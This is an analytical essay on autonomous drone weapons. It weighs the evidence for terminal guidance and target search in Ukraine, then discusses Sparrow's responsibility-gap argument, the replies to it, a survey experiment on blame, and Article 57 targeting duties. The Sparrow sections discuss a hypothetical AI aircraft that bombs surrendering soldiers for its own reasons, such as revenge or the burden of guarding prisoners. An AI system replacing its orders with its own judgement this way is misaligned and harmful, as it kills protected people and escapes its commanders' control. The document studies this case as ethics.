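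Viewers can easily read too much into video of drone strikes. In April 2026 a clip appeared online of a Ukrainian drone striking Russian vehicles. Dagens' *A fix to manpower needs?* (2026) covered it under a headline about drones attacking trucks "on their own". Its evidence that the drone had locked on to the vehicle was the lack of visible manual corrections in the final descent.

Some invented numbers show how weak this evidence is. Suppose that nine in ten dives under software control look smooth, and so do six in ten dives by a pilot. An observer who starts with even odds and then sees a smooth dive should put the chance of software control at

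0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6,

up from 0.5. And this concerns only who was steering. A drone that steers itself perfectly may still be following a truck that a person picked out.

The operator's screen recording, the settings loaded before launch, and the orders would be better evidence, but they belong to the side that launched the drone, which may want to exaggerate its technology or hide its mistakes. UNIDIR concludes that any rule based on a broad idea of autonomy would be hard to enforce, and this seems right for enforcement by outsiders. An army investigating its own strike has much better access to the evidence, provided it has kept the records.

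UNIDIR's prediction that such drones would fail "constantly" in a complex setting is less convincing. It may well be true, but UNIDIR gives no count of failures in Libya, and the same obstacles that make it hard to learn how the drones worked make it hard to learn how often they failed.

### What the pilot still does in Ukraine

Small attack drones in Ukraine usually carry a camera that gives the pilot a first-person view, so soldiers call them FPV drones. The pilot needs two radio links, one to receive the picture and another to send commands. Jamming can break either link, and so can trees or a hill if the drone drops behind them as it nears the target. The pilot therefore tends to lose control just before impact, when accuracy matters most.

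Russian and Ukrainian crews both face this problem, and both armies have responded with terminal guidance. Typically, the pilot flies the drone to the target area, sees a vehicle on the screen and marks it. Software then follows the vehicle in the camera's picture and steers the drone towards it, even if the links fail. In *Without GPS and constant communication*, an article from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman says such software does not "understand" the situation as an operator does.

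The pilot thus mostly determines what the drone attacks. He has watched the road, perhaps for several minutes, and chosen which vehicle to hit before the software takes over the steering.

A developer can automate much of an attack and still leave the choice of target to a person, as with one Ukrainian interceptor drone. It attacks the large Shahed-type drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. Jet-powered versions of these fly at 500 to 600 kilometres an hour, covering about a kilometre and a half in ten seconds. In Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator*, the Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov says that the operator selects a target with one click, the interceptor flies towards it, and the software recognises it on approach and guides the rest of the attack.

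UNN's *Next-generation interceptors* reports that, according to the Ministry of Defence, 95 per cent of the process from launch to destruction is automated. The remaining step is choosing the target. The percentage is a poor measure of autonomy because it does not take into account which step remains. A process could be 95 per cent manual and still leave the choice of target to software.

### What the figures count

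Ukraine's Ministry of Defence published the results of what it called the first large test of automatic guidance under a single scenario in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones with AI* (September 2026). The ministry ran the test with Brave1, the state's programme for developing new weapons, and seven companies took part. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six of the seven passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase.

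This is better evidence than an advertisement, because the ministry set the same task for everyone and one company failed it. The standard is still fairly easy to meet by luck. If a product hits with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of at least two hits in three is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

A product that misses three times in ten (*p* = 0.7) has a 0.784 probability of passing. If all seven products were like this, one would expect five or six to pass. The result therefore fits a hit rate of 70 per cent as well as one of 90. These hit rates also apply to a test range, where the crews were not under fire.

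The announcement does not make clear how much of the choosing the drones did. LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026) describes the same trial as one of "automatic re-targeting" and says the drones had to acquire the target independently. In English, "re-targeting" suggests that the drone picks a new target, while the ministry's own English text calls the function "automatic guidance", which suggests that it does not. The target was a known vehicle, and the description of the test mentions no other vehicle that a drone might have hit by mistake, so the test as described could not show which reading is right.

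The ministry also said that the number of successful strikes using AI guidance had increased tenfold since the beginning of the year. It gave no starting number, so the increase could have been from 50 strikes to 500 or from 5,000 to 50,000. Crews could also have achieved it by launching ten times as many of these drones, with no improvement in accuracy.

The ministry also says that Ukrainian units use more than 70 different systems with AI or computer vision to strike targets. LB.ua, citing the ministry, reports that over 200 Ukrainian companies make AI drones and that soldiers can choose among 46 AI products on a state marketplace. These figures indicate a large industry, but they don't measure how many of the drones in the air on a given day have terminal guidance, or how many crews switch it on.

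One of the most specific claims about hit rates with and without guidance comes from a manufacturer. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the head of The Fourth Law, told UNITED24 Media that his company's guidance module had made drone strikes two to four times as effective while adding only 10 per cent to the cost. If one drone in five had been hitting its target before, two to four in five would hit with the module, and the cost of each hit would fall by between 45 and 73 per cent. If two in five had already been hitting, a fourfold improvement would be impossible. The claim therefore depends heavily on the starting hit rate, which Azhnyuk does not give in the quotation.

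A buyer would also want to know what "effective" means, and whether the comparison involved similar crews and targets under similar jamming. Crews may save the guided drones for their best pilots, which would raise the measured improvement, or for the most heavily jammed targets, which would lower it. The claim is plausible, because a drone that stays on course after losing its link should hit more often, but the seller is the only source for the size of the improvement.

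Neither the ministry's figures nor Azhnyuk's show how often drones hit the wrong target. A drone that destroys a farmer's van may be counted as a miss or not counted at all.

### Drones sent out to search

Some Ukrainian drones may locate targets themselves, rather than only follow an object that a pilot has marked. In May 2025 Fedorov announced a "mother drone" that carries two FPV drones up to 300 kilometres. He said the smaller drones could then locate and hit aircraft, air-defence systems and infrastructure by themselves, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's AI-powered 'mother drone' sees first combat use, minister says*. A few days earlier, the company Strategy Force Solutions had claimed the first combat missions for a system matching that description. UNITED24 Media relays the company's account and its estimate that a $10,000 mission replaces missiles costing $3 million to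 $5 million. Both the minister and the company were promoting the weapon, and neither said what a person had chosen before a particular strike.

Recent claims about a drone called Hornet go further. Nick Brown of the defence publisher Janes told the BBC that developers had trained the system on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment, according to *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026). He described Ukraine launching hundreds of these munitions towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and using AI to direct them onto military targets "as they find them".

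If Brown is right, Hornet can work like the searching munition with a trained recogniser. No pilot has marked a particular truck at launch, and the road may look quite different after a flight of about an hour at 160 kilometres an hour. But Brown was describing a capability, and "use AI to direct them" could also mean that an operator watches a video link and approves each dive. The drone in the Dagens clip was also a Hornet type, and the article described it only as locking on to vehicles. As with Brimstone, we can't tell from the weapon's name which kind of attack took place.

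One analyst in the UNN article believes that AI selects and recognises targets in nearly every published long-range strike on Russian supply lines, because distance keeps the operator from having full control. Distance is a plausible reason for developers to want such software, but the claim about the strikes has the weakness of all inferences from video. Another expert in the same article expects operators to remain necessary in the medium term. He describes the operator guiding the drone to the area and the drone searching for the target itself if the link then fails. He warns that an error on a 200-kilometre flight could endanger friendly troops or civilians, but he mentions no case in which this happened.

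As of autumn 2026, there are serious claims that Ukraine sends out drones to find targets of a given kind. The published accounts by Fedorov, Strategy Force Solutions and Brown do not document a particular strike in which no operator chose the target, though such strikes may well have happened.

The ministry's assurance does not settle the matter either. The ministry says that AI makes strikes more effective but that "a human still makes the decision to carry out a strike". When a pilot marks a truck, that decision is to attack the truck, but when a crew sends a Hornet towards an area, it could be only to launch the drone. The assurance could be true in both cases, although in the second nobody may have looked at the truck before the drone hit it.

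### If the drone loses the truck

Defenders of lock-on argue that it only carries out a human decision, and United States policy likewise relies on whether an operator has selected the target. This is a fair description as long as the drone keeps the chosen truck in view. From 500 metres away, a drone flying at 25 metres a second reaches the truck in 20 seconds, so the pilot's knowledge of the road is still recent. A bus might still pull up beside the truck in that time, and the pilot could turn the drone away only if the link was working. Otherwise the attack would continue on a decision that is still his, even though he would now like to take it back.

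The description fits less well when the drone loses the truck. Suppose the link has failed and the truck passes behind a barn for four seconds. At ten metres a second, it travels 40 metres out of sight. The developers must have decided beforehand what the drone does then. It could break off, which wastes the attack but spares anything the pilot did not choose. Or it could fly on to where the truck should be and, rather like a shell, hit whatever is there.

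Or it could look for the truck again, a function the UNN article calls "automatic target reacquisition". In most cases the same truck comes out from behind the barn and the drone resumes its dive. But suppose the army truck stops behind the barn, and a farmer's truck of the same size and colour comes out first. The software compares the farmer's truck with its stored picture of the army truck, finds a good match and steers the drone towards it.

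When the farmer's truck appears, the software is doing what a searching munition does. For a few seconds it is looking for a kind of thing, and no person has picked out the thing it finds. The pilot certainly never decided to attack the farmer, so one could call this a mistake in carrying out the pilot's decision, as when a bullet meant for one man hits another. But a bullet, unlike the software, does not compare possible targets. The risk is far smaller than with a long flight over unseen ground, because the stored picture is only seconds old and the search covers only a few dozen metres.

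Again with invented numbers, suppose that a drone loses its target in one dive out of five, that a similar vehicle is close by in a quarter of those cases, and that the software then follows the wrong one half the time. The share of dives that end on the wrong vehicle is

0.2 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.025,

or one in forty. On an empty road it would be close to zero. In a military column, where there is always a similar vehicle nearby, it would be one in ten, but there the wrong vehicle is probably another army truck. The danger is greatest on a busy road that soldiers and civilians share.

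A human pilot could make the same mistake after losing sight of the truck, but he might notice something odd about the second truck and turn away because he is unsure. Developers can imitate some of this caution by making the drone break off unless the match is very close. They then have to choose how close, knowing that a stricter rule will save some farmers and let some army trucks escape.

The pilot does not make that choice during the 20-second dive, and he may not know what it was. If he believes that the drone breaks off when it loses a target, but it actually searches again, then he has marked one truck and unknowingly authorised an attack on any similar truck nearby. The strike on the farmer still carries out human decisions, but other people made the decision that the drone should search again.

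## Sparrow's case of the surrendering soldiers

A drone that loses sight of an army truck behind a barn and hits a farmer's truck instead is still carrying out decisions that its pilot and developers made. The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow asked what would follow if a weapon made the decision itself. His example in *Killer Robots* is an uncrewed aircraft, directed by advanced artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly shown that they want to surrender.

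In Sparrow's case, the aircraft knows what it is doing and has reasons for it. It has not mistaken the column for something else or received a confused order. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or it may want revenge for other robots that the enemy has destroyed. A human pilot who did this would face a charge of war crimes. Sparrow asks whom we should put on trial when there is no pilot.

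### The argument in steps

Sparrow concludes that we could not fairly try anyone, and that it would therefore be wrong to use such weapons. His argument has five premises:

1. An army may use a weapon only if we can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. We cannot justly hold the programmers responsible, because the weapon makes choices that they did not predict or encourage.
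3. We cannot justly hold the commanding officer responsible, because the officer's orders influence the weapon but do not determine what it does.
4. We cannot hold the weapon responsible, because we cannot punish it.
5. There is nobody else to hold responsible.

Sparrow defends the first premise as a matter of respect. If nobody accepts responsibility for killing our enemies, he thinks, we are treating them like vermin. The relatives of the dead are also entitled to know who killed them and why. Responsibility matters for a practical reason too, because courts cannot prosecute a war crime without a defendant. Sparrow accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is to blame. He objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible, and he thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

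Sparrow gives two reasons for excusing the programmers. First, they may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, in which case responsibility simply moves to whoever sends it into battle. The second and more important reason applies to a weapon that learns from experience. Sparrow thinks blaming its programmers for what it later chooses would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

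Armies usually prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do with artillery. An officer who orders a barrage knows that some shells may land off target, and must answer for the people they kill. Sparrow agrees that this would be fair if autonomous weapons were merely unpredictable. But armies want smart weapons because they expect them to hit the right targets more reliably than shells do. He infers that a weapon's autonomy must consist in choosing its own targets rather than in being unpredictable. If the weapon does choose them, punishing the officer means punishing someone for a decision they did not control.

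We could lock up or destroy the weapon, but Sparrow doesn't count this as punishment unless the machine suffers, and suffers seriously enough that we would owe it recompense if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person, and sending it to war would be as grave as sending a soldier. The Gradient calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection and argues against it, but even Sparrow's critics seldom propose putting the aircraft on trial.

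Sparrow compares learning weapons to child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes real decisions, so the adults who give the orders do not fully control what happens, yet the child is too young to answer for it. The problem does not depend on the child being unreliable, since a child assassin may be a surer way to kill a particular person than a bomb dropped from a great height. Sparrow imagines a range of cases, from things with so little autonomy that only their users can be responsible to full moral agents, who answer for themselves. He expects learning weapons to enter the range between these two and stay there for the foreseeable future.

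### Matthias and machines that learn

Andreas Matthias named this kind of problem in *The responsibility gap* in 2004, three years before Sparrow's paper. He began with the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires them to know the relevant facts and be free to act differently. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual transfers control from the maker to the user by describing what the machine will do. In Matthias's example, someone who burns down a house while using a candle normally is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no one expects candles to explode.

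Some accidents are nobody's fault, even with ordinary machines. For example, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole. Matthias says that in such cases society blames no one and shares the cost. He sees a new problem with a vehicle that steers itself and learns from its own journeys which ground is easy to cross. If this vehicle falls into a hole, the technician has given no command, and the programmer can say it acted on experience it gained on Mars.

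His other main example is a lift in an office tower that keeps adjusting to how people move through the building. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and a costly meeting goes ahead without her. Because the lift learns by trial and error, its makers cannot remove all its errors without stopping it from learning.

Matthias argues that the responsibility gap arises when people lose control of a machine, whether or not it has reasons of its own, so his argument covers far simpler systems than Sparrow's aircraft. He thinks that giving up machines that learn is unrealistic and that law and morality will have to adapt, while Sparrow thinks that armies should do without the weapons.

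Matthias mentions missile targeting systems among the machines that act out of their makers' sight. But distance is a weaker reason for a responsibility gap than learning, since gunners still answer for a shell that they can't call back either. If a missile applies the same rules on every flight, its manual can describe them, and by Matthias's own account responsibility then passes to the people who use it.

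### Which weapons the argument fits

For a missile locked on one truck, the argument fails at the third premise. The crew chose the truck, and the missile's steering doesn't make that choice any less theirs. Sparrow agrees, since he thinks weapons that only work out their own path or pursue a target within narrow limits raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. If the men in the truck raise a white flag five seconds after launch, the missile will still hit them. That is terrible, and perhaps nobody is to blame for it, but the same thing can happen with a shell.

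Sparrow's argument is harder to apply to a munition that searches for its own targets. He describes LOCAAS, an American project for a small munition that would search 33 square miles, identify targets such as missile launchers, and select one of three warhead settings. He writes that the capacity to choose targets distinguishes autonomous weapons from existing ones, and LOCAAS seems to have it. Yet he concludes that existing autonomous weapons are still comparable to long-range weapons that may go astray. These views are consistent only if matching an object to a profile that people wrote does not count as choosing in the sense his argument requires.

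There is good reason to think that Sparrow's case does not apply to munitions that search for tanks. Imagine that the crews of ten tanks have climbed out and are standing beside them with their hands up when such a munition attacks the column. The deaths are the same as in Sparrow's case, but the munition has not decided that prisoners are too much of a burden, because it cannot detect surrender. *Twenty seconds to comply* (Sparrow, 2015) discusses weapons that cannot tell when soldiers have given up, and calls this a profound and little-studied problem. It is a strong objection to some uses of searching munitions, but the responsibility lies with the people who sent a weapon that could not recognise surrender to a place where soldiers might surrender.

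If a drone does all its learning before delivery, its developers can test how often it is right and tell the buyer. Matthias's manual would be less exact than usual but still useful. If the drone keeps learning in service, the program tested last month no longer exists, and the premise about programmers becomes much more plausible. The premise about the commander gains less plausibility, because an officer who launches a drone knowing that it has changed since it was last tested has made a risky decision and can answer for that.

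Even this drone has learned only how to recognise what people told it to attack, whereas Sparrow's aircraft replaces its orders with its own judgement. The responsibility gap therefore arises only if a weapon is independent enough that its act is no longer its users' act, but not enough of a moral agent to be responsible for the act itself. Homing missiles and searching munitions are not independent enough, and neither is any weapon whose published description makes clear what it does. Whether a weapon of the required kind is possible depends partly on which theory of agency is right.

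*Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019) defines a responsibility gap in a way that makes these conditions easier to check. There is a gap if an agent that can decide but is not a moral agent does something, no one is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same thing would be responsible. Himmelreich notices that animals seem to fit this definition too. If a dog bites a visitor even though its owner took every reasonable care, there is a gap, but few people would say that keeping dogs is therefore wrong. So Sparrow's conclusion does not follow from the existence of a gap without his first premise, that a gap of this kind is intolerable in war.

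### Robillard's denial that the weapon decides

In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, Robillard (2018) replies to Sparrow and to the objection by Purves and colleagues that autonomous weapons cannot act for the right reasons. He thinks autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle and that his opponents presuppose something incoherent. On his view, what they call the weapon's decisions reduce to decisions that people made earlier.

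In a note on his example, Sparrow says that the aircraft might not represent its reasons to itself in the form he gives them. They are the reasons an observer would attribute to it by taking Dennett's intentional stance. He adds that armies might well program weapons with objectives that could lead to such a massacre, such as attacking enemy morale or gathering information about new bombs. But if somebody told the aircraft to attack enemy morale and set no limit on how, the bombing looks more like faithfully pursuing a dreadful objective than rebelling, and a prosecutor would want to know who wrote that objective.

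Sparrow can answer that deciding without being responsible is coherent, because child soldiers do it. This is a fair answer if the weapon decides as a child does, but Robillard denies that it does.

Robillard's reply also doesn't show that anyone is to blame for the strike. The weapon's decision may reduce to a hundred earlier human decisions without any of those people having done wrong. Perhaps one engineer collected pictures, another chose a threshold, and an official approved the results, all with reasonable care. Tracing the strike to them explains where it came from and removes the mysterious decision-maker from Sparrow's story, but finding a guilty person requires examining how well each of them did the job.

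### Himmelreich on controlling a risk

An officer might control less than each strike and still control enough. In Himmelreich's example, a commander orders a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and the drone wrongly identifies surrendering soldiers as legitimate. He defines one sufficient form of control. A commander controls an outcome if there is an order such that

- if the commander gives it, the outcome occurs in all relevantly similar situations, and
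- if the commander does not give it, the outcome does not occur in any of them.

Suppose the drone would bomb surrendering soldiers on 2 of every 100 patrols like this one. The commander controls whether soldiers who surrender in this region face that 2 per cent risk, because the order always creates it and the drone doesn't create it without the order. The commander does not control whether the drone bombs this particular column, since the same order leads to no such bombing on the other 98 patrols. Himmelreich thinks control over the risk is enough to support part of the commander's responsibility.

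Here he disagrees with Matthias, who dismissed a statistic of this kind. Matthias wrote that knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance is no guarantee against errors, so it cannot answer the question of responsibility. That seems too strict, because we hold drunk drivers responsible even though most of them get home without hitting anyone and none can say beforehand which pedestrian is in danger. We blame them in large part for choosing to take the risk.

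We also blame the driver because the risk was unreasonable. A mayor who opens a new road knows that somebody will probably die on it within ten years, and by Himmelreich's test the mayor controls that risk, but we would not call the mayor guilty of the first death. Himmelreich can accept this because he uses "responsible" broadly, to include people who must explain themselves and perhaps apologise but are not always to blame. But Sparrow was asking whom to put on trial, which is a much more serious matter than having to explain oneself.

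Himmelreich also sets aside what the commander knows. If the manufacturer has hidden the drone's failures, the commander still controls whether soldiers face the risk, but may reasonably believe there is none. Control alone would then be a poor basis for blaming the commander. Himmelreich limits his claim to commanders who have an actual choice not to launch.

### Simpson and Müller on tolerable error

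Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, attack the comparison with child soldiers. They accept that children sometimes leave a gap in responsibility, as when two ten-year-old boys murdered a toddler in 1993, which their parents presumably could not have foreseen. But when the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in central Africa, uses child soldiers, nobody doubts that its leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped him are responsible. Giving a deadly task to a person or machine that isn't competent to do it is negligent, just as it would be negligent to hand a learner the car keys and stay at home.

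This reply to Sparrow's third premise is strong when the bad result was foreseeable, but weaker when a weapon has passed every test and then does something nobody expected. Simpson and Müller have a separate account of such cases, taken from engineering.

A regulator sets a bridge's tolerance level, which is how reliable the bridge must be. If the weight limit is 5 tons and the bridge collapses under a 7-ton truck, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is responsible. But a flood of a size expected once in 300 years may bring down a bridge that was built and used properly. The deaths are then no one's fault, because making the bridge stronger would have wasted money needed elsewhere.

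Simpson and Müller want the same arrangement for autonomous weapons. Public authorities would set the tolerance level, engineers would build to it, and commanders would use the weapon only in the conditions it covers. Anyone who failed in their duty would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If everyone did their duty, some wrongful deaths could still occur for which nobody would be to blame. They thus replace Sparrow's gap with a smaller one, which they argue is acceptable. Someone may still owe compensation, as the maker of a useful drug may owe it to the few patients it harms.

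How many such deaths are acceptable? Simply reducing the total is not enough, and they borrow an example to show why. Twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy cuts everybody's risk to 1 in a million, which leaves 20 expected deaths. Another cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million:

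19,000,000 ÷ 19,000,000 + 1,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 1 + 10 = 11 expected deaths.

The second policy saves nine more lives by making a million people five times less safe than they were, and most of us would object on their behalf. Simpson and Müller therefore require that the weapons put the other side's civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and that this risk be as low as is technically feasible. If both conditions hold, those civilians gain from the change, though the soldiers the machines replace gain more.

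This argument works only if all of "the other side's civilians" gain. Suppose an army replaces artillery with munitions that search for military trucks. People in the villages may be much safer, while farmers whose lorries resemble army trucks may be in more danger. The average risk falls, but the farmers are in the position of the unlucky million. To meet their own standard, Simpson and Müller would have to compare the risks group by group, and a country at war rarely has the figures for that.

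For simplicity, Simpson and Müller count only civilians as victims of wrongful attacks, which leaves out the surrendering soldiers in Sparrow's case. They allow for other definitions, so the theory is easy to extend to these soldiers, but regulators would then have to test how a weapon behaves when soldiers surrender as well as how it behaves around civilians.

The regulator is the least convincing part of the comparison. An official who approves an unsafe bridge answers to the people who drive across it, but a defence ministry that approves a weapon sets the tolerance level for risks that fall mostly on foreigners, who cannot vote the government out. Simpson and Müller see this problem and give international organisations a duty to hold badly governed states to account, but well-governed states also have an interest in setting lenient limits for their own weapons. Their slogan is that governments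 should regulate these weapons, not ban them.

They also dispute Sparrow's first premise, or at least the idea of respect behind it. People might once have thought artillery a disrespectful way to kill, but hardly anyone does now, so robots may come to seem normal too. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) based his case more on respect. A response published later that year, also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), denied that autonomous weapons differ in this way from weapons that armies already accept. Getting used to a weapon does not make it right to use, but critics of autonomous weapons need to explain why killing people with a shell is more respectful than killing them with a robot.

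### Accepting responsibility in advance

If no one is responsible for what a weapon does, perhaps someone could volunteer to be. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must answer for every act in war. They propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high enough standing accepts responsibility for whatever the machines do. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) call accepting moral responsibility for an autonomous weapon a moral gambit. As a chess player gives up a piece without being sure of regaining the loss, a general who accepts this responsibility risks his moral standing on a machine that may not act as he expects.

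The proposal has practical advantages. Relatives of the dead would know whom to ask. A general who had to sign the document would probably read the test results more carefully, and might refuse. The proposal also partly answers Sparrow's worry about injustice to officers, since nobody would be punished for a weapon's acts without having agreed to it.

Agreeing in advance to take the blame for someone else's crime does not make a person guilty of it. If a man promised to go to prison for any murder his brother might commit, no decent court would hold him to it, because punishing him would not be punishing the murderer. Some other burdens do transfer by agreement, such as paying compensation or resigning from office, and ministers sometimes resign over mistakes they knew nothing about. A blank cheque can therefore settle who pays compensation and who explains what happened, but not who deserves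 punishment.

A general who signs with good information, by contrast, knows the risk and chooses to impose it. He would be responsible for that choice even without a signature, for Himmelreich's reasons, but the signature is useful as evidence that he knew the risk.

### Who answers for the objective

Sparrow offers little defence of his fifth premise, that nobody else is available. He considers the programmer and the commanding officer, but more people are involved in setting a searching munition's objective. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues that we can settle who is responsible by looking at the military chain of command. Miller (2025) proposes a framework for responsibility for these weapons, and thinks that even the unpredictability of self-learning ones need not rule out their use under restricted conditions.

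Four groups of people influence what the weapon is set to hit. The table lists each group's decisions and some ways the group could make them badly.

| Who | What they decide | Examples of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Those who write the target profile | What counts as a match, and how close it must be | Hiding or overlooking the fact that the profile also fits ambulances |
| Those who approve the weapon | Whether the tests are good enough, and in what conditions forces may use it | Approving it for towns after testing it in a desert |
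| Those who set the mission | The kind of target, the area and the time limit | Sending it to a place where soldiers are likely to surrender |
| Those who launch it | Whether to fire now, given what they can see and hear | Firing after a report that the tank crews have given up |

In the case of the ten tanks with their crews standing beside them, the people who wrote the target profile did nothing wrong by describing a tank accurately, provided they told the buyer that the munition cannot recognise surrender. An official who knew this should have approved the munition only for situations in which surrender was unlikely or someone could call off the attack. If the official set that limit and a staff officer ignored it, the staff officer bears most of the blame. If the radio operator at the launch site had just heard that the enemy was giving up, and the crew fired anyway, the quality of the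 profile hardly matters.

Blame of this kind doesn't come in a fixed amount. When a driver runs a red light in a car whose mechanic botched the brakes, the mechanic's carelessness doesn't halve the driver's guilt. Each answers for their own failure, although a court may have to divide the compensation between them. Moral blame also doesn't replace the legal duties of people who plan or decide on an attack.

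The division also depends on each person knowing what the others have done. A crew that has never learned the munition's limits cannot stay within them, and whoever failed to train the crew is then at fault.

Sometimes the munition will kill people who had surrendered even though all four groups acted carefully. Simpson and Müller would say that nobody is blameworthy. Somebody still has to explain the deaths to the families, pay compensation and decide whether to withdraw the munition, and the obvious candidate is the state that used it. Sparrow could regard such deaths as accidents of war if they were rare. But if they became typical of the weapon, officials would foresee them, and those who kept approving it would be at fault. A lasting gap in responsibility is therefore unlikely for a weapon that goes on applying its makers' rules, as long as somebody keeps count of these deaths.

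Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, reaches a similar view by considering the user. He distinguishes systems that extend a human will from systems that replace it, and argues that people who use a system to extend their will can keep control and responsibility. A munition sent after ten tanks that its crew has just watched drive into a valley extends the crew's will fairly well. One sent into a province for nine hours to find whatever it can does so only weakly, though the people who sent it are just as answerable.

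### Whom people blame

Kneer and Christen (2024) turned Sparrow's case into an experiment in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*. They wanted to test the philosopher John Danaher's idea of a "retribution gap", in which people want someone punished whenever a machine does harm, but nobody deserves punishment. Danaher fears that people may then blame the wrong party or lose trust in the law.

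They recruited 398 people online in the United States, Japan and Germany. After they removed those who failed an attention check, answered too fast or were not native speakers, 307 remained: 103 Americans, 87 Japanese and 117 Germans. Everyone read that a General Smith had sent a combat aircraft to attack a metal factory, and that its pilot had dropped a bomb on surrendering soldiers and killed them all. About half, chosen at random, read that the pilot was Woods, an experienced human. The others read that it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the bombing was, and how causally and morally responsible the pilot and the general were.

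Participants judged the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held EMEX2 less morally responsible than Woods, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. Still, EMEX2's average responsibility rating was above the middle of the scale overall and in the American and German samples, and close to the middle in Japan. Sparrow had written that people typically "baulk" at holding a machine morally responsible, but these participants mostly did not.

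The general received more blame for sending EMEX2 than for sending Woods, by 0.58 to 0.73 standard deviations, but participants rated the general as less responsible for the robot's crime than Woods was for his own. When Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings for pilot and general, they found no significant difference between the general and Woods and the general and EMEX2. Participants seem to have moved some of the blame from the robot to the general and left the rest with the robot.

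The totals may still have differed, since only about 40 to 60 people read each version in each country and a modest difference could easily go undetected. Kneer and Christen write at one point that people partly excuse superiors who work with an autonomous system instead of a human, but their participants' ratings of the general show the opposite. An earlier paper, *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022), measured punishment instead of asking for ratings. Kneer and Christen report that superiors in that experiment escaped punishment more easily when they had delegated a task to a machine. The two studies' results may differ because people can call a general more responsible and still punish him less, or because the tasks were different.

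Neither experiment can show who deserves blame. Feier and colleagues say that their findings alone need not have any moral significance. Kraaijeveld (2019) goes further in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, arguing that the urge to see someone suffer for a robot's harm cannot justify punishing anyone when there is no clear candidate for blame. The ratings still matter to a government deciding how to explain such a strike to the public, or to a lawyer choosing a jury.

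The results are also of little use for judging the weapons that armies use now. Kneer and Christen told participants that EMEX2 could make its own decisions, but it is doubtful whether a searching munition can. They also asked about only two candidates for blame. Participants could not blame the people who wrote EMEX2's objectives or approved it for combat, so some may have blamed the machine because they had no better option. The study would be closer to the cases in Libya and Ukraine if it replaced the pilot with a munition that has a stored profile, and let participants blame the munition's developers and the officials who tested it.

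People with something to hide could still exploit the willingness to blame a machine. Danaher worried that manufacturers and users might encourage it, and the "rogue drone" headlines about Libya show how readily such stories spread without encouragement. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, considers this kind of evasion a more pressing danger than machines acquiring moral standing. He fears that commanders will use the systems as a pretext for giving up their own responsibility for judgement, especially under pressure to act faster than an opponent. A commander who does that is still responsible in the ordinary way, so his case does not fall into Sparrow's gap.

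## Additional Protocol I, Article 57, and who must verify the target

Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take every feasible step to check that the target is a military objective and not a civilian, a civilian object or something with special protection, such as a hospital. A commander who blames a munition for a bad strike still has to explain what he did beforehand to find out what it would hit.

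An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A tank qualifies by its nature, while a bus full of troops qualifies by its use, and only for as long as that use lasts. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a bus that has carried soldiers but is back in civilian service by the time of the strike.

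### Who must verify, and how thoroughly

When diplomats drafted Article 57, Switzerland and Austria argued that only senior commanders could realistically carry out its duties. According to Sari, most state practice now rejects that limit. The British military manual extends the duties even to individual soldiers who open fire on their own initiative, provided they have some discretion over the attack. The pilot who marks a truck for a drone and the staff officer who sets the search area for a Harpy therefore both have to verify their targets. An engineer who wrote the target profile years earlier did not plan or decide upon any attack, so Article 57 probably does not bind him. The Protocol separately obliges states to review the legality of new weapons.

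The United States, Israel and Turkey never ratified the Protocol, but the duty still binds them as customary international law, the rules that states generally follow and accept as binding. According to the Red Cross's study of customary law, the duty also applies in civil wars such as Libya's.

Because the article requires only what is "feasible", attackers must try to verify the target but don't have to succeed. The drafters considered saying that attackers "shall ensure" they had identified a military objective, but Britain called that unrealistic. A crew that hits a bus after taking every practicable precaution may not have broken any rule. What is practicable depends partly on the danger to soldiers sent to take a closer look and on how many reconnaissance aircraft are available.

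States differ on how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Norway requires that this be more likely than not, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. Sari thinks the certainty required varies with the military advantage and the danger of a mistake.

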